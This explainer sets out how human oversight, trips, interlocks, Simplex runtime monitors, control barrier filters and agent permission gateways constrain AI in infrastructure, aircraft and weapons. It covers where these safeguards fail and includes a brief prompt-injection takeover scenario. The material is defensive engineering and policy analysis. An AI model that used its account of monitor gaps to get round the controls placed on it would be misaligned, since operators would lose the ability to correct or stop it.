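# Human oversight and deterministic safeguards required for AI in critical systems

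## What do human oversight and deterministic safeguards mean?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors what an AI system does and can step in before it causes harm. A deterministic safeguard is a control that follows fixed rules, gives the same output for the same input, and can block or replace the AI's action. Governments, armed forces, international bodies and AI developers ask for one or both when AI is used in power grids, aircraft, hospitals or weapons, where an error can kill people or stop an essential service. They usually also want limits on what the AI can access and evidence that it works. Factory machines have long had emergency stop buttons, and much of the vocabulary that regulators now apply to AI comes from the engineering standards for those buttons.

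### Critical systems

A critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury, large-scale damage or the loss of an essential service. Many critical systems run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies give dams, wastewater plants and automated traffic control as examples.

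Whether a system is critical depends on the consequences of its failure, however simple or advanced its software. The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach. It places its strictest duties short of a ban on "high-risk" systems, and one way for a system to qualify is to be a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, redefined that term as a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or whose failure endangers them. An AI that serves only convenience or efficiency falls outside this definition unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a program that tunes a boiler to save fuel is not a safety component if the worst result of a fault is a larger gas bill, but it is one if a bad setting could burst the boiler, even if its maker intended it only to save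 fuel.

Loss of service can matter even when nobody is hurt. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (amended text compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### Advice and action

Some AI systems only advise. They produce a forecast, warning or recommendation, and a person or another machine acts on it. Others act themselves, for example by opening a valve, steering a car or sending a command. CISA and its partners describe a fictional advisory system that predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. They list a modest risk for it, that the operator replaces equipment too early. They urge more caution with "active" systems, which influence control directly, because a problem can grow before the operators notice it. AI agents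 are active systems because they take actions through software tools instead of only answering. They are usually built on a language model.

An AI system meant only to advise can end up effectively making decisions, without any change to its software, if people routinely follow its advice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, describes how police in Durham, England, introduced a program in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this and says that where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it ran by itself. An assurance that an AI "only advises" is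 therefore not reliable until someone has checked how often people depart from the advice.

### Why learned models trouble safety engineers

In conventional software, an engineer specifies what the program must do, writes code to do it, and tests the code against the specification. Machine learning replaces much of this with data. Developers show a model many examples and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from two international standards bodies, gives the fullest account of how this affects safety engineering. The Bureau of Indian Standards republished it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

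The first difficulty in TR 5469 is that learned models lack a specification. The choice of training data takes its place, so engineers have no written requirement for a given behaviour to test against. Learned models are also harder to repair, for a related reason. In conventional safety software, each hazard has its own countermeasure, which engineers can usually test separately. In a learned model, training examples added to fix one hazard may disturb the model's behaviour on another.

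Small changes to a model's input can also cause large changes in its output. An attacker can completely change the model's answer by altering an image so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers have achieved a similar effect with stickers on physical objects. Sensor noise or a hardware fault may also shift the output, even without an attacker. TR 5469 adds that altered inputs that fool one model generally fool models with different designs. A second neural network that checks the first may therefore share its weakness.

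Safety engineers also have to identify possible failures in advance, which is harder than describing them afterwards. A model learns nothing about situations absent from its training data, and conditions can change after training, such as when the season changes or a technician replaces a sensor with a slightly different type. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The EDPS attributes the failure to lighting and obstacles that the training data underrepresented.

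TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology, such as a simple linear formula, under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods where those standards fall short. No known set of methods reduces the risk of Class III enough. Deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of calculation, are more likely to belong in Class II or III.

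### Deterministic does not mean safe

AI can be deterministic, and being deterministic does not make a system safe, though discussions of AI safety often assume otherwise. Many AI models are deterministic algorithms, as TR 5469 acknowledges. Their outputs look random because the range of possible inputs is too large for anyone to foresee the result. Language models commonly vary their answers because engineers usually build randomness in, as CISA and its partners explain. An engineer who removes the randomness, and controls the hardware and software closely enough, can make a neural network give exactly the same output each time it receives the same input, even if that output is wrong.

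A fixed rule can fail in the same way. Safety engineers call this a "systematic failure", which follows deterministically from some cause and disappears only when someone changes the design, the procedure or another relevant factor. For example, a rule that shuts down a reactor vessel at 180 degrees won't protect a vessel that cracks at 160, even if the rule runs exactly as written. The Boeing 737 MAX is a real case. Its manoeuvring software, MCAS, was conventional automation with no learned model, and it sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little training and information to override it reliably, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS uses the case as an example of a poor division of work between people and machines, but it also shows that software isn't safe just because it follows rules.

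A short, fixed rule has few enough cases that an engineer can read it, test it at its limits and sometimes prove what it will do. That is a good reason to put such a rule between a complicated model and a dangerous machine, provided that someone has done these checks and that the sensors feeding the rule are accurate.

### Functional safety, safe states and fallbacks

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of making protective functions work correctly when people need them. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, applies across industries. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, quote the standard's definition of a safety function as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" for a specific hazardous event. Their plainest example is the emergency stop. The standard also grades protective functions by how often they are allowed to fail, using four safety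 integrity levels (SILs).

A safe state is a condition in which the system does no harm if left alone, such as a closed valve or a stopped vehicle. Not every system can easily reach one. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a hospital ventilator that switches itself off harms the patient. Such systems need a fallback, meaning the non-AI automation or manual operation that takes over when the AI fails or someone turns it off. CISA and its partners recommend that operators set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs drop below a safety or performance limit. The fallback may perform worse than the AI. Egawa and Mariani call such a back-up "suboptimal" and accept even a "null action" (doing nothing) where that is safe. Some designs add a runtime monitor, a component that checks the AI's behavior and switches to the fallback automatically.

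Least privilege is the rule, taken from computer security, that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. The generator model above needs to read sensor data but not to send commands, so it should have no means of sending them. CISA and its partners apply the same idea to networks, preferring designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no persistent connection into the plant.

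### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three categories by a person's place in the loop, and people now use the same terms for AI in general.

- **In the loop:** the action does not take effect until a person approves it. A program proposes a dose of insulin, and the pump delivers it only after a nurse presses "confirm".
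- **On the loop:** the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A car holds its lane and speed on the motorway, and the driver can brake at any moment.
- **Out of the loop:** the system acts with no person involved. An airbag fires within a fraction of a second of a crash.

Having a human in the loop differs from having one on the loop in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action, whereas with a human on the loop it goes ahead, so an inattentive supervisor there provides no protection. Leaving people out can be right, as with the airbag, when no human could react in time and engineers have tested the mechanism thoroughly.

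Real arrangements are less clear-cut than these terms suggest. *Principles into Practice*, from the Centre for Military Ethics, adds "over the loop" for a commander who has strategic oversight but may lack the information or the means to intervene in a particular action. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. DiNapoli (2026) finds in *The End of the Loop* that the phrase "human in the loop", as used in US defence, simplifies the relation between people and automation.

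The law scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that the usual definition is misleading and that policymakers should regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of carelessly adding a person. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a similar view from computer science, noting that these set-ups involve many technical design decisions and that their failures are often outside the person's control. The person can also make things worse. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who cannot see black ice, wonders why the autonomous car is going so slowly, and takes over.

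For these reasons, the EDPS defines human oversight as more than a person's presence. At least one person must actively monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) scales the effort to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where the danger to people's rights is high. Whether overseers who meet that definition actually catch errors is a question for experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong.

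### Four kinds of requirement

Nearly everything that authorities and companies demand of AI in critical systems falls under four headings, and each answers a different failure.

Human oversight is meant to catch output that fits the model's data but is wrong because of something a person knows that the data doesn't include. For example, a model may recommend more pressure in a pipe that a crew is repairing that morning. Deterministic fallback deals with an AI that stops working or goes outside safe limits, especially when this happens faster than a person can respond. Restricted access limits how far an error can spread and what an attacker can gain by taking control of the AI. One way to take control is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model processes. Reliability testing should keep an unfit model out of service and, if it continues during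 use, reveal when a once-reliable model has drifted.

The four safeguards overlap on purpose because each has a gap. People are slow and get tired. A fallback takes over only under conditions its designers foresaw. An AI with narrow access can still give the wrong command to the one pump it is allowed to control, and tests cannot include situations nobody imagined. Several safeguards can also fail together, so their number is a poor measure of safety unless they are independent of each other. For example, if the AI, its fallback and the operator's screen all depend on one faulty sensor, all three will be wrong at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

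### What "required" means

A ministry, a general and a supplier can all say that human oversight is "required" and mean quite different things.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What can follow from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Everyone within its scope | Fines, removal from the market, liability in court |
| Military directive | Forces and officials under the authority that issued it | Discipline or a halted programme, though that authority can also change the rule |
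| Official guidance | Nobody | No direct penalty |
| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law, regulator or contract adopts it | Loss of a certificate or of an easy way to show compliance |
| Contract term | The parties to the contract | Loss of service, termination, damages |

A law in the top row may be in force before its duties apply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the AI Act's high-risk obligations start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. The Act also excludes AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, cites a Californian bill that would require real-time monitoring and human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure,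 but the bill binds nobody unless it is enacted.

Voluntary guidance can sound mandatory. The CISA document carries the names of nine agencies from seven countries, including the FBI and the US National Security Agency, and tells operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop. But its disclaimer reads, "All actions taken under this document are voluntary".

Voluntary texts gain force when a law refers to them. According to Htin, Texas gives developers a safe harbour from liability if they follow a recognised framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. In the EU, technical standards give companies a practical way to comply with the AI Act, and the European Union cited the standards' delay as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. Work on AI and functional safety is unfinished. TR 5469 describes methods but does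 not require them, and one part of a planned technical specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

Contracts can cover some of what laws and standards leave out. A buyer can insist on the right to switch off an AI feature, as CISA and its partners suggest, and a developer can forbid certain uses of its model. The amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its AI model to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the law.

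## How does a deterministic safeguard limit what an AI can do?

A deterministic safeguard is a separate device between an AI and the equipment it controls. The AI can issue any command, but the command takes effect only if the device lets it through. Engineers developed these devices to guard against operator mistakes and faulty software, and many need little change when a neural network issues the commands. Some are as simple as a switch that cuts the power to a motor, while others recalculate every command many times a second. Simpler devices are easier to check but interrupt the AI more often.

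### Interlocks and trips

A hard interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lift whose doors cannot open while it moves and which cannot move while its doors are open. In a hard-wired version, a switch on the doors is part of the motor's power circuit. If an AI ordered the lift to move with its doors open, the lift would stay still because the motor would have no current.

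Chemical plants and refineries use safety instrumented systems. Each has a sensor, a small computer that compares the reading with a fixed limit, and a "final element" such as a shut-off valve. When the reading crosses the limit, the system trips, meaning it puts the plant into a safe state. IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industries, requires the system to be independent enough of the ordinary control system that a control fault does not disable the trip. In a plant run by an AI, this suggests using a separate sensor, computer and valve, and a limit that the AI cannot change. Engineers also give each trip a safety integrity level, which specifies how reliable it must be.

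The limit has to allow for the time the trip takes to work. Suppose an AI fills a tank whose level must not pass 5.00 m, and the level can rise 2 cm per second. Detection and valve closure take 10 seconds, so the level may rise another 20 cm after it crosses the trip point. The sensor may also read 5 cm too low. The highest trip point that still protects the tank is therefore:

5.00 m − (0.02 m/s × 10 s) − 0.05 m = 4.75 m

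In the worst case, the sensor shows 4.75 m when the true level is 4.80 m, and the valve finishes closing just as the level reaches 5.00 m. A careful engineer would set the trip point lower, since this calculation leaves no margin for a valve that has stiffened with age.

An operator who needs ten minutes to notice an alarm, find the cause and close the valve cannot replace this trip. The tank can fill from empty in 250 seconds, a little over four minutes, so even an alarm at the bottom of the tank would not give the operator enough time. With an alarm at 4.00 m, the operator could protect the tank only if the level rose no faster than about 0.16 cm per second, less than a tenth of the actual rate of 2 cm per second. Designers can do this calculation before anyone installs the AI to determine whether human oversight could be fast enough.

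### Limiting the command

An output limiter, or clamp, forces each command into a permitted range. Hobbs and colleagues write the simplest version, for a permitted range of −1 to 1, as max(−1, min(1, u)), where u is the controller's command. A command of 0.4 passes unchanged, and a command of 7 becomes 1. Designers can also limit how quickly a command may change, so that a motor does not jump from full forward to full reverse.

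A limiter is easy to test, but a basic one doesn't account for what the equipment is doing. It blocks absurd commands but can allow a reasonable one at the wrong time. For example, a limiter that caps the tank's inflow at 2 cm per second can work as designed and still let the tank overflow. To prevent this, a safeguard must also measure the state of the system and predict the effect of the command.

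### Switching to a trusted controller

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to the problem of testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering them. Its best-known description is in the computer scientist Lui Sha's 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, describes the paper as presenting a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Engineers also call the approach runtime assurance, because the checking happens during operation.

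A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, and a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. A monitor selects which one controls the equipment. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, states that when nobody can determine whether a command is correct, the system rejects it if it might lead to instability and allows it otherwise.

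The monitor needs an exact definition of a state from which the backup can still save the system. It is not enough that nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but no brakes can now prevent it from doing so. Let C be the set of states that break no safety rule, and let φ(t; x) be the state that the system reaches after t seconds if it starts in state x and the backup controller takes over at once. The set of recoverable states is:

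R = {x : φ(t; x) is in C for every t ≥ 0}

The monitor then looks one control step ahead. Let F(x, u) be the state one step after the system receives command u in state x. The switching condition is:

- if F(x, u_AI) is in R, send the AI's command, u_AI;
- otherwise, send the backup controller's command.

To prove that this works, suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. The monitor accepts the AI's command only if the next state will also be recoverable. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup takes over and, by definition, keeps the system in a recoverable state. The system therefore stays recoverable whatever the AI commands. Since the proof assumes nothing about the AI, developers can retrain or replace the model without having to prove this again. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the method should add to some existing confidence in the main controller and cannot substitute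 for it.

In the tank, the backup is a command to close the valve. With the valve fully open, the recoverable levels go up to 4.80 m, and allowing for sensor error lowers the switching point to a reading of 4.75 m. The trip is a very small Simplex system. For an aircraft or a robot, R may be too complicated to calculate in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the predicted next state and check that it breaks no rule and ends in a state known to be safe. The simulation is usually manageable but becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

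The simulation also reduces what engineers must prove about the backup, because the system can follow the last path that passed the check if the backup fails to find a new safe one. Even a neural network can then propose escape routes, as long as a trusted monitor checks each one before the system relies on it.

A weak backup leaves the AI less freedom, because R contains only the states from which that backup can recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Sha also says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the switch, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers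 assumed could occur.

Designers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. If the monitor returns control as soon as the danger passes, the system may switch rapidly between the AI and the backup controller and wear out its actuators. A "latched" design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval.

In 2017, the standards organisation ASTM International adopted this pattern for unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as the first ASTM standard for runtime assurance in such aircraft and see it as a near-term way to certify controllers that cannot meet traditional standards. The title of the 2021 edition refers to aircraft generally, and the edition allows designs that filter commands instead of switching controllers.

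### Making the smallest safe correction

Switching is abrupt. A car that avoided collisions only by braking as hard as possible would be safe but unpleasant to ride in. With a control barrier function, a filter can instead change the AI's command only as much as safety requires.

The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside a safe set of states and zero at its edge. The filter then limits how fast h may fall. For a system whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, the inequality is:

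∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The designer chooses the function α, which increases with h and is zero when h is zero. This lets h fall quickly when the system is far from the edge, where α(h) is large, but prevents it from falling at the edge, where α(h) is zero, so the system cannot cross. The filter picks the command closest to the AI's, by minimising ‖u − u_AI‖², from those that satisfy the inequality and that the equipment can carry out.

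For the tank, let y be the sensor reading in centimetres and u the inflow in centimetres per second. The designer can set h = 475 − y, which keeps the earlier margins for delay and sensor error, and choose α(h) = 0.05h. The inequality then becomes u ≤ 0.05 × (475 − y). Suppose the AI always commands the full 2 cm per second. The filter changes nothing up to a reading of 435 cm, allows 1 cm per second at 455 cm, and closes the valve at 475 cm. If the AI reduces the inflow by itself near the top, the filter may never change its commands.

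Choosing h takes more care when a command acts indirectly. Braking changes a car's speed at once but its distance from a wall only later, so h cannot depend on distance alone. Hobbs and colleagues use h = 2d − v², where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed towards it, and units are chosen so that the strongest braking equals 1. h is zero when the car can only just stop in time.

The inequality may also have no solution. If the tank's valve leaked slightly even when shut, for example, no available command would satisfy the inequality at 4.75 m. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study how this happens when safety rules conflict with actuator limits. They derive tests that show in advance where a solution exists, but only for linear systems. Other designs need a separate backup for when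 the filter finds no solution.

Researchers have tried these filters on physical machines. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers car safety systems and robots that must walk across stepping stones. At the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders upload code to control a group of small robots, staff do not check each program for collisions. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a barrier filter adjusts the program's commands when robots come too close, without using any information about how the program works. A company that runs an AI model it did not build and cannot inspect is in a similar position, although the robots' motion is simple enough for engineers to calculate the full safe set.

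### Collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has one of the longest service records of any runtime safeguard. It is designed to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The system repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes within a safety margin of the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

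In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and the instructor, in another aircraft, ordered the student three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) acted and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor was supervising closely and responded correctly, but could only talk to the unconscious student.

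Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes another save, of an F-22 in June 2020. These counts come from different dates and cover different aircraft, so they do not add up to a single total. They are good evidence that the design works in service, but weak evidence of how often it fails, because they leave out needless activations and the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory's figure that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from ground collisions is the developer's own estimate.

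Air forces have found the system's record persuasive. After an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up installation of the system, and the US released new flight software for testing in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel plans to fit the system to its F-16s. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will install it on two types of carrier aircraft.

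The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. The pilot can interrupt a manoeuvre or switch the system off. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a component it depends on has failed. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to, and the engineers used the results to decide how late the system should act. They counted an activation as justified if less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this restraint was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

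Auto GCAS overrides a human pilot, but its logic would be the same if an AI were flying. Its success is less certain to carry over to other hazards. The ground is stationary and mapped, and one familiar manoeuvre usually avoids it, while a self-driving car in city traffic has none of these advantages.

### Permission rules for AI agents

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and give its settings. The safeguard is an ordinary program outside the model, often called a gateway. It compares each request with fixed rules, then carries it out, refuses it or holds it for a person to approve. The gateway should also keep the passwords and keys, since an agent that holds them could bypass the check.

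For example, a water company might let an agent read every sensor and set three named pumps to between 40 and 80 percent of full speed, with at most four changes an hour. Code that the agent cannot change enforces these rules. It rejects any request to alter the chlorine dose because no rule allows it, even if an attacker has taken over the agent completely through prompt injection. An instruction in the agent's prompt to leave the chlorine alone would not guarantee this, because the model may ignore or misread it.

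These rules limit what the agent can do but do not improve its decisions. If they allow a pump to run at 80 percent, the agent can run it at that level into a burst pipe. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent that can read confidential files and send email can leak those files. A very general tool can make the rules ineffective. If the gateway lets an agent run any command on a computer, limiting one named pump program does little to restrict the agent's control of the pump, because the agent can write another program.

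Sha's paper describes a case where fixed rules do guarantee a correct result. An unverified program sorts a list through a trusted component that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The component then checks that the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. The guarantee is complete because checking whether a list is sorted is far easier than sorting it quickly. Few of the tasks that companies give to agents are this easy to check. No short program can check whether a maintenance plan is wise, for example, so fixed rules can only limit the damage from a bad one.

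### Where fixed rules fail

A safeguard covers only the hazards its designers wrote down. The tank's trip prevents an overflow, but it does nothing if the AI empties the tank and ruins a pump that should not run dry. Each hazard needs its own rule, and the rules can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. A system that deals with the more urgent danger first would avoid the ground and might then cross the boundary. Engineers can build one system that weighs both dangers together, but this greatly increases cost and development time.

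The mathematical guarantees have a similar gap because they hold for a model of the machine, and real machines rarely follow their models exactly. Designers can require safety under every disturbance within a stated range, such as any wind up to a certain speed. This requires wider safety margins, which further restrict what the AI can do, and it still doesn't guarantee safety in stronger winds.

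A safeguard with the right rule can still fail if its sensor is wrong. If the AI and the trip read the same level sensor and it sticks at 4.00 m, the AI keeps filling the tank and the trip never fires. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, as the Air Force Research Laboratory notes, so errors in either can make it respond wrongly. Adding a second sensor of the same type gives limited protection, because both may fail for the same reason. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about duplicate computers, and favours different algorithms or kinds of sensor that are less likely to share a fault. In the tank, a mechanical float switch would back up an electronic gauge better than another gauge of the same model would.

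A protective function can become a hazard when it relies on a single faulty sensor, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software was meant to push the nose down when the aircraft pitched up too steeply. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that crashed, the active sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down as designed. When the pilots corrected the aircraft, the software could activate again. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's revised version does not act if the two sensors' readings disagree, activates only once per event, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

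The original MCAS would have failed several of the requirements that Auto GCAS had to meet. One requirement was that the system must not act on information from a failed component. The Auto GCAS engineers had considered, for example, a faulty navigation sensor that could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. The two systems also differed in what their designers assumed about bad inputs and in how easily a pilot could intervene.

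A safeguard can also trip when nothing is wrong. A false alarm may shut down a refinery or spoil a mission, and people who experience enough of them disable the safeguard. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The acceptable balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on the consequences of each. A lift door that reopens for no reason is a small nuisance, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid crushing one passenger. Engineers can reduce both kinds of error by using three sensors and tripping the system when any two cross the limit, so that one faulty sensor cannot cause or prevent a trip by itself.

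Machines that cannot simply stop need a more elaborate backup. While someone decides what to do, a fixed-wing aircraft may fly in a safe circle and a spacecraft may stay in an orbit that avoids other objects, but the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel. A ventilator's backup must keep delivering breaths indefinitely. As the backup's job gets harder, the backup has to become more complex, and the design loses the simplicity that made it trustworthy.

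Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job. The extra monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and another target for attackers.

### What the standards ask for

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers three uses of AI. AI can form part of the safety function itself, as when a camera model stops a saw after detecting a hand. It can control equipment that a conventional safety function protects. It can also help engineers design a safety function. The second use is the easiest to justify under existing standards, because engineers can develop and test the conventional safety function by established methods and need not prove that the AI is reliable, as they must for the saw.

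Unlike TR 5469, the planned TS 22440 series would include requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for the uses of AI that TR 5469 covers, including architectures that combine AI with conventional safety functions, and for the use of AI to verify them. Engineers are to apply it alongside existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* proposes guidance for Part 2, and Part 3 will contain worked examples. DIN lists Part 1 as a project that began in February 2025. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026, and national standards bodies can still change a text at that stage. Until the series is final, an engineer who puts a fixed trip around an AI has to justify it under IEC 61508 or IEC 61511, with TR 5469 as advice.

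## What are operators of power, water and other infrastructure told to do?

Most of what governments tell infrastructure operators about AI is advice. Cybersecurity agencies published detailed documents on AI in operational technology in December 2025 and on AI agents in May 2026, and operators can ignore both without penalty. Binding rules in the United States require less. Companies on the main electricity grid must meet cybersecurity standards whatever technology they use, and Montana requires a written risk policy for some AI in critical infrastructure. Two California bills would have imposed stricter duties, but neither became law. The EU has gone further by classing some infrastructure AI as high-risk, though the duties for such systems do not yet apply.

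### Where AI belongs in a plant

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its eight partners uses the Purdue model, a common way to divide an industrial network into levels. Sensors and valves are at level 0, the controllers that run them at level 1, control-room software at level 2 and site-wide systems at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's office networks. Narrow predictive models, such as one that spots early signs of a failing pump, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, on data that the plant has exported.

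CISA and its partners give their firmest warning about large language models (LLMs), writing that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it can invent a plausible but false answer. This wording doesn't exclude every learned model. The agencies' own list of uses includes small pre-trained models that run inside some modern controllers and help keep equipment in a known safe state. The agencies give no reliability figure for such models, and they also warn that AI may not meet the safety certifications that infrastructure requires. An engineer who wants to use a learned model at level 1 therefore has to look to the functional safety standards, which don't yet fully cover AI.

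### Human approval and the return to non-AI control

The agencies advise limiting active AI control without a human in the loop but do not specify how much control is too much. If a system only makes recommendations, the operator can put them through the existing change-management process, in which an engineer reviews a proposed change before anyone makes it. If the AI updates control logic itself, the agencies suggest adding points at which a person must intervene. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the equipment's state could trigger them. For example, an AI might adjust a pump freely between 60 and 70 percent of full speed but need approval for 75 percent, or for any change while an independent pressure gauge's reading does not match the AI's data.

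Their reasons are safety and latency, since an AI may respond too slowly for the strict timing of a control process. Waiting for a person to approve an action adds more delay. Human approval therefore suits changes that can wait, such as tomorrow's pumping schedule, and fixed automatic controls have to handle the rest.

The agencies also leave operators to choose the thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. For example, an AI might set pump speeds to keep a reservoir at the right level. The operator might return to the old level controller if a command arrives more than two seconds late or a sensor stops reporting, since either suggests that something has broken. The operator might also switch back if the AI's predicted level is wrong by more than 10 cm three times in a row, which suggests that the model has drifted.

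The agencies add that operators can move from these fixed thresholds to anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behaviour, as they gain experience. This may catch subtler faults. But if the detector is a learned model, the operator loses the short, checkable rule that made the safeguard trustworthy, so it would be safer to keep the fixed limits and add anomaly detection to them.

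The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to return to operating the plant manually. They recommend training teams to check the AI's output against other evidence, including voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses. They also want incident plans to explain how to bypass or replace a failed AI.

### Sending data out without letting the AI in

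An AI outside the plant needs readings from inside it. In a "pull" design, the AI's server connects to the control network to fetch them, which requires a standing route through the firewall. An attacker who takes over the server can try to use that route to reach the controllers. In a "push" design, a computer inside the plant sends out copies of the readings, and the firewall refuses any connection that starts outside, so an attacker who takes over the server has no standing route to the controllers.

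Besides push designs, CISA and its partners recommend an intermediary that passes on only the data or summaries the AI needs. Where data must reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfers and a holding area that staff can audit. These measures are a form of network segmentation, which means dividing a network so that a break-in on one part does not spread to the others.

Push-only transfer suits an AI that only advises. An AI that controls a valve must be able to send commands in, so its operator has to rely on permission rules and trips instead. Even with push-only transfer, a compromised advisory AI can do harm by giving bad advice to a person who trusts it.

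The one-way flow also does not protect the data after they leave. The agencies single out engineering records, such as network diagrams and safety documentation, because they remain useful to an attacker for years. Pressure and temperature readings are normally short-lived, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them much longer. Some vendors now sell control devices with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. The agencies tell buyers to ask whether the product can run on site without a connection, where the vendor hosts its models and whether the vendor will train on the operator's data.

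### A maintenance system for a generator

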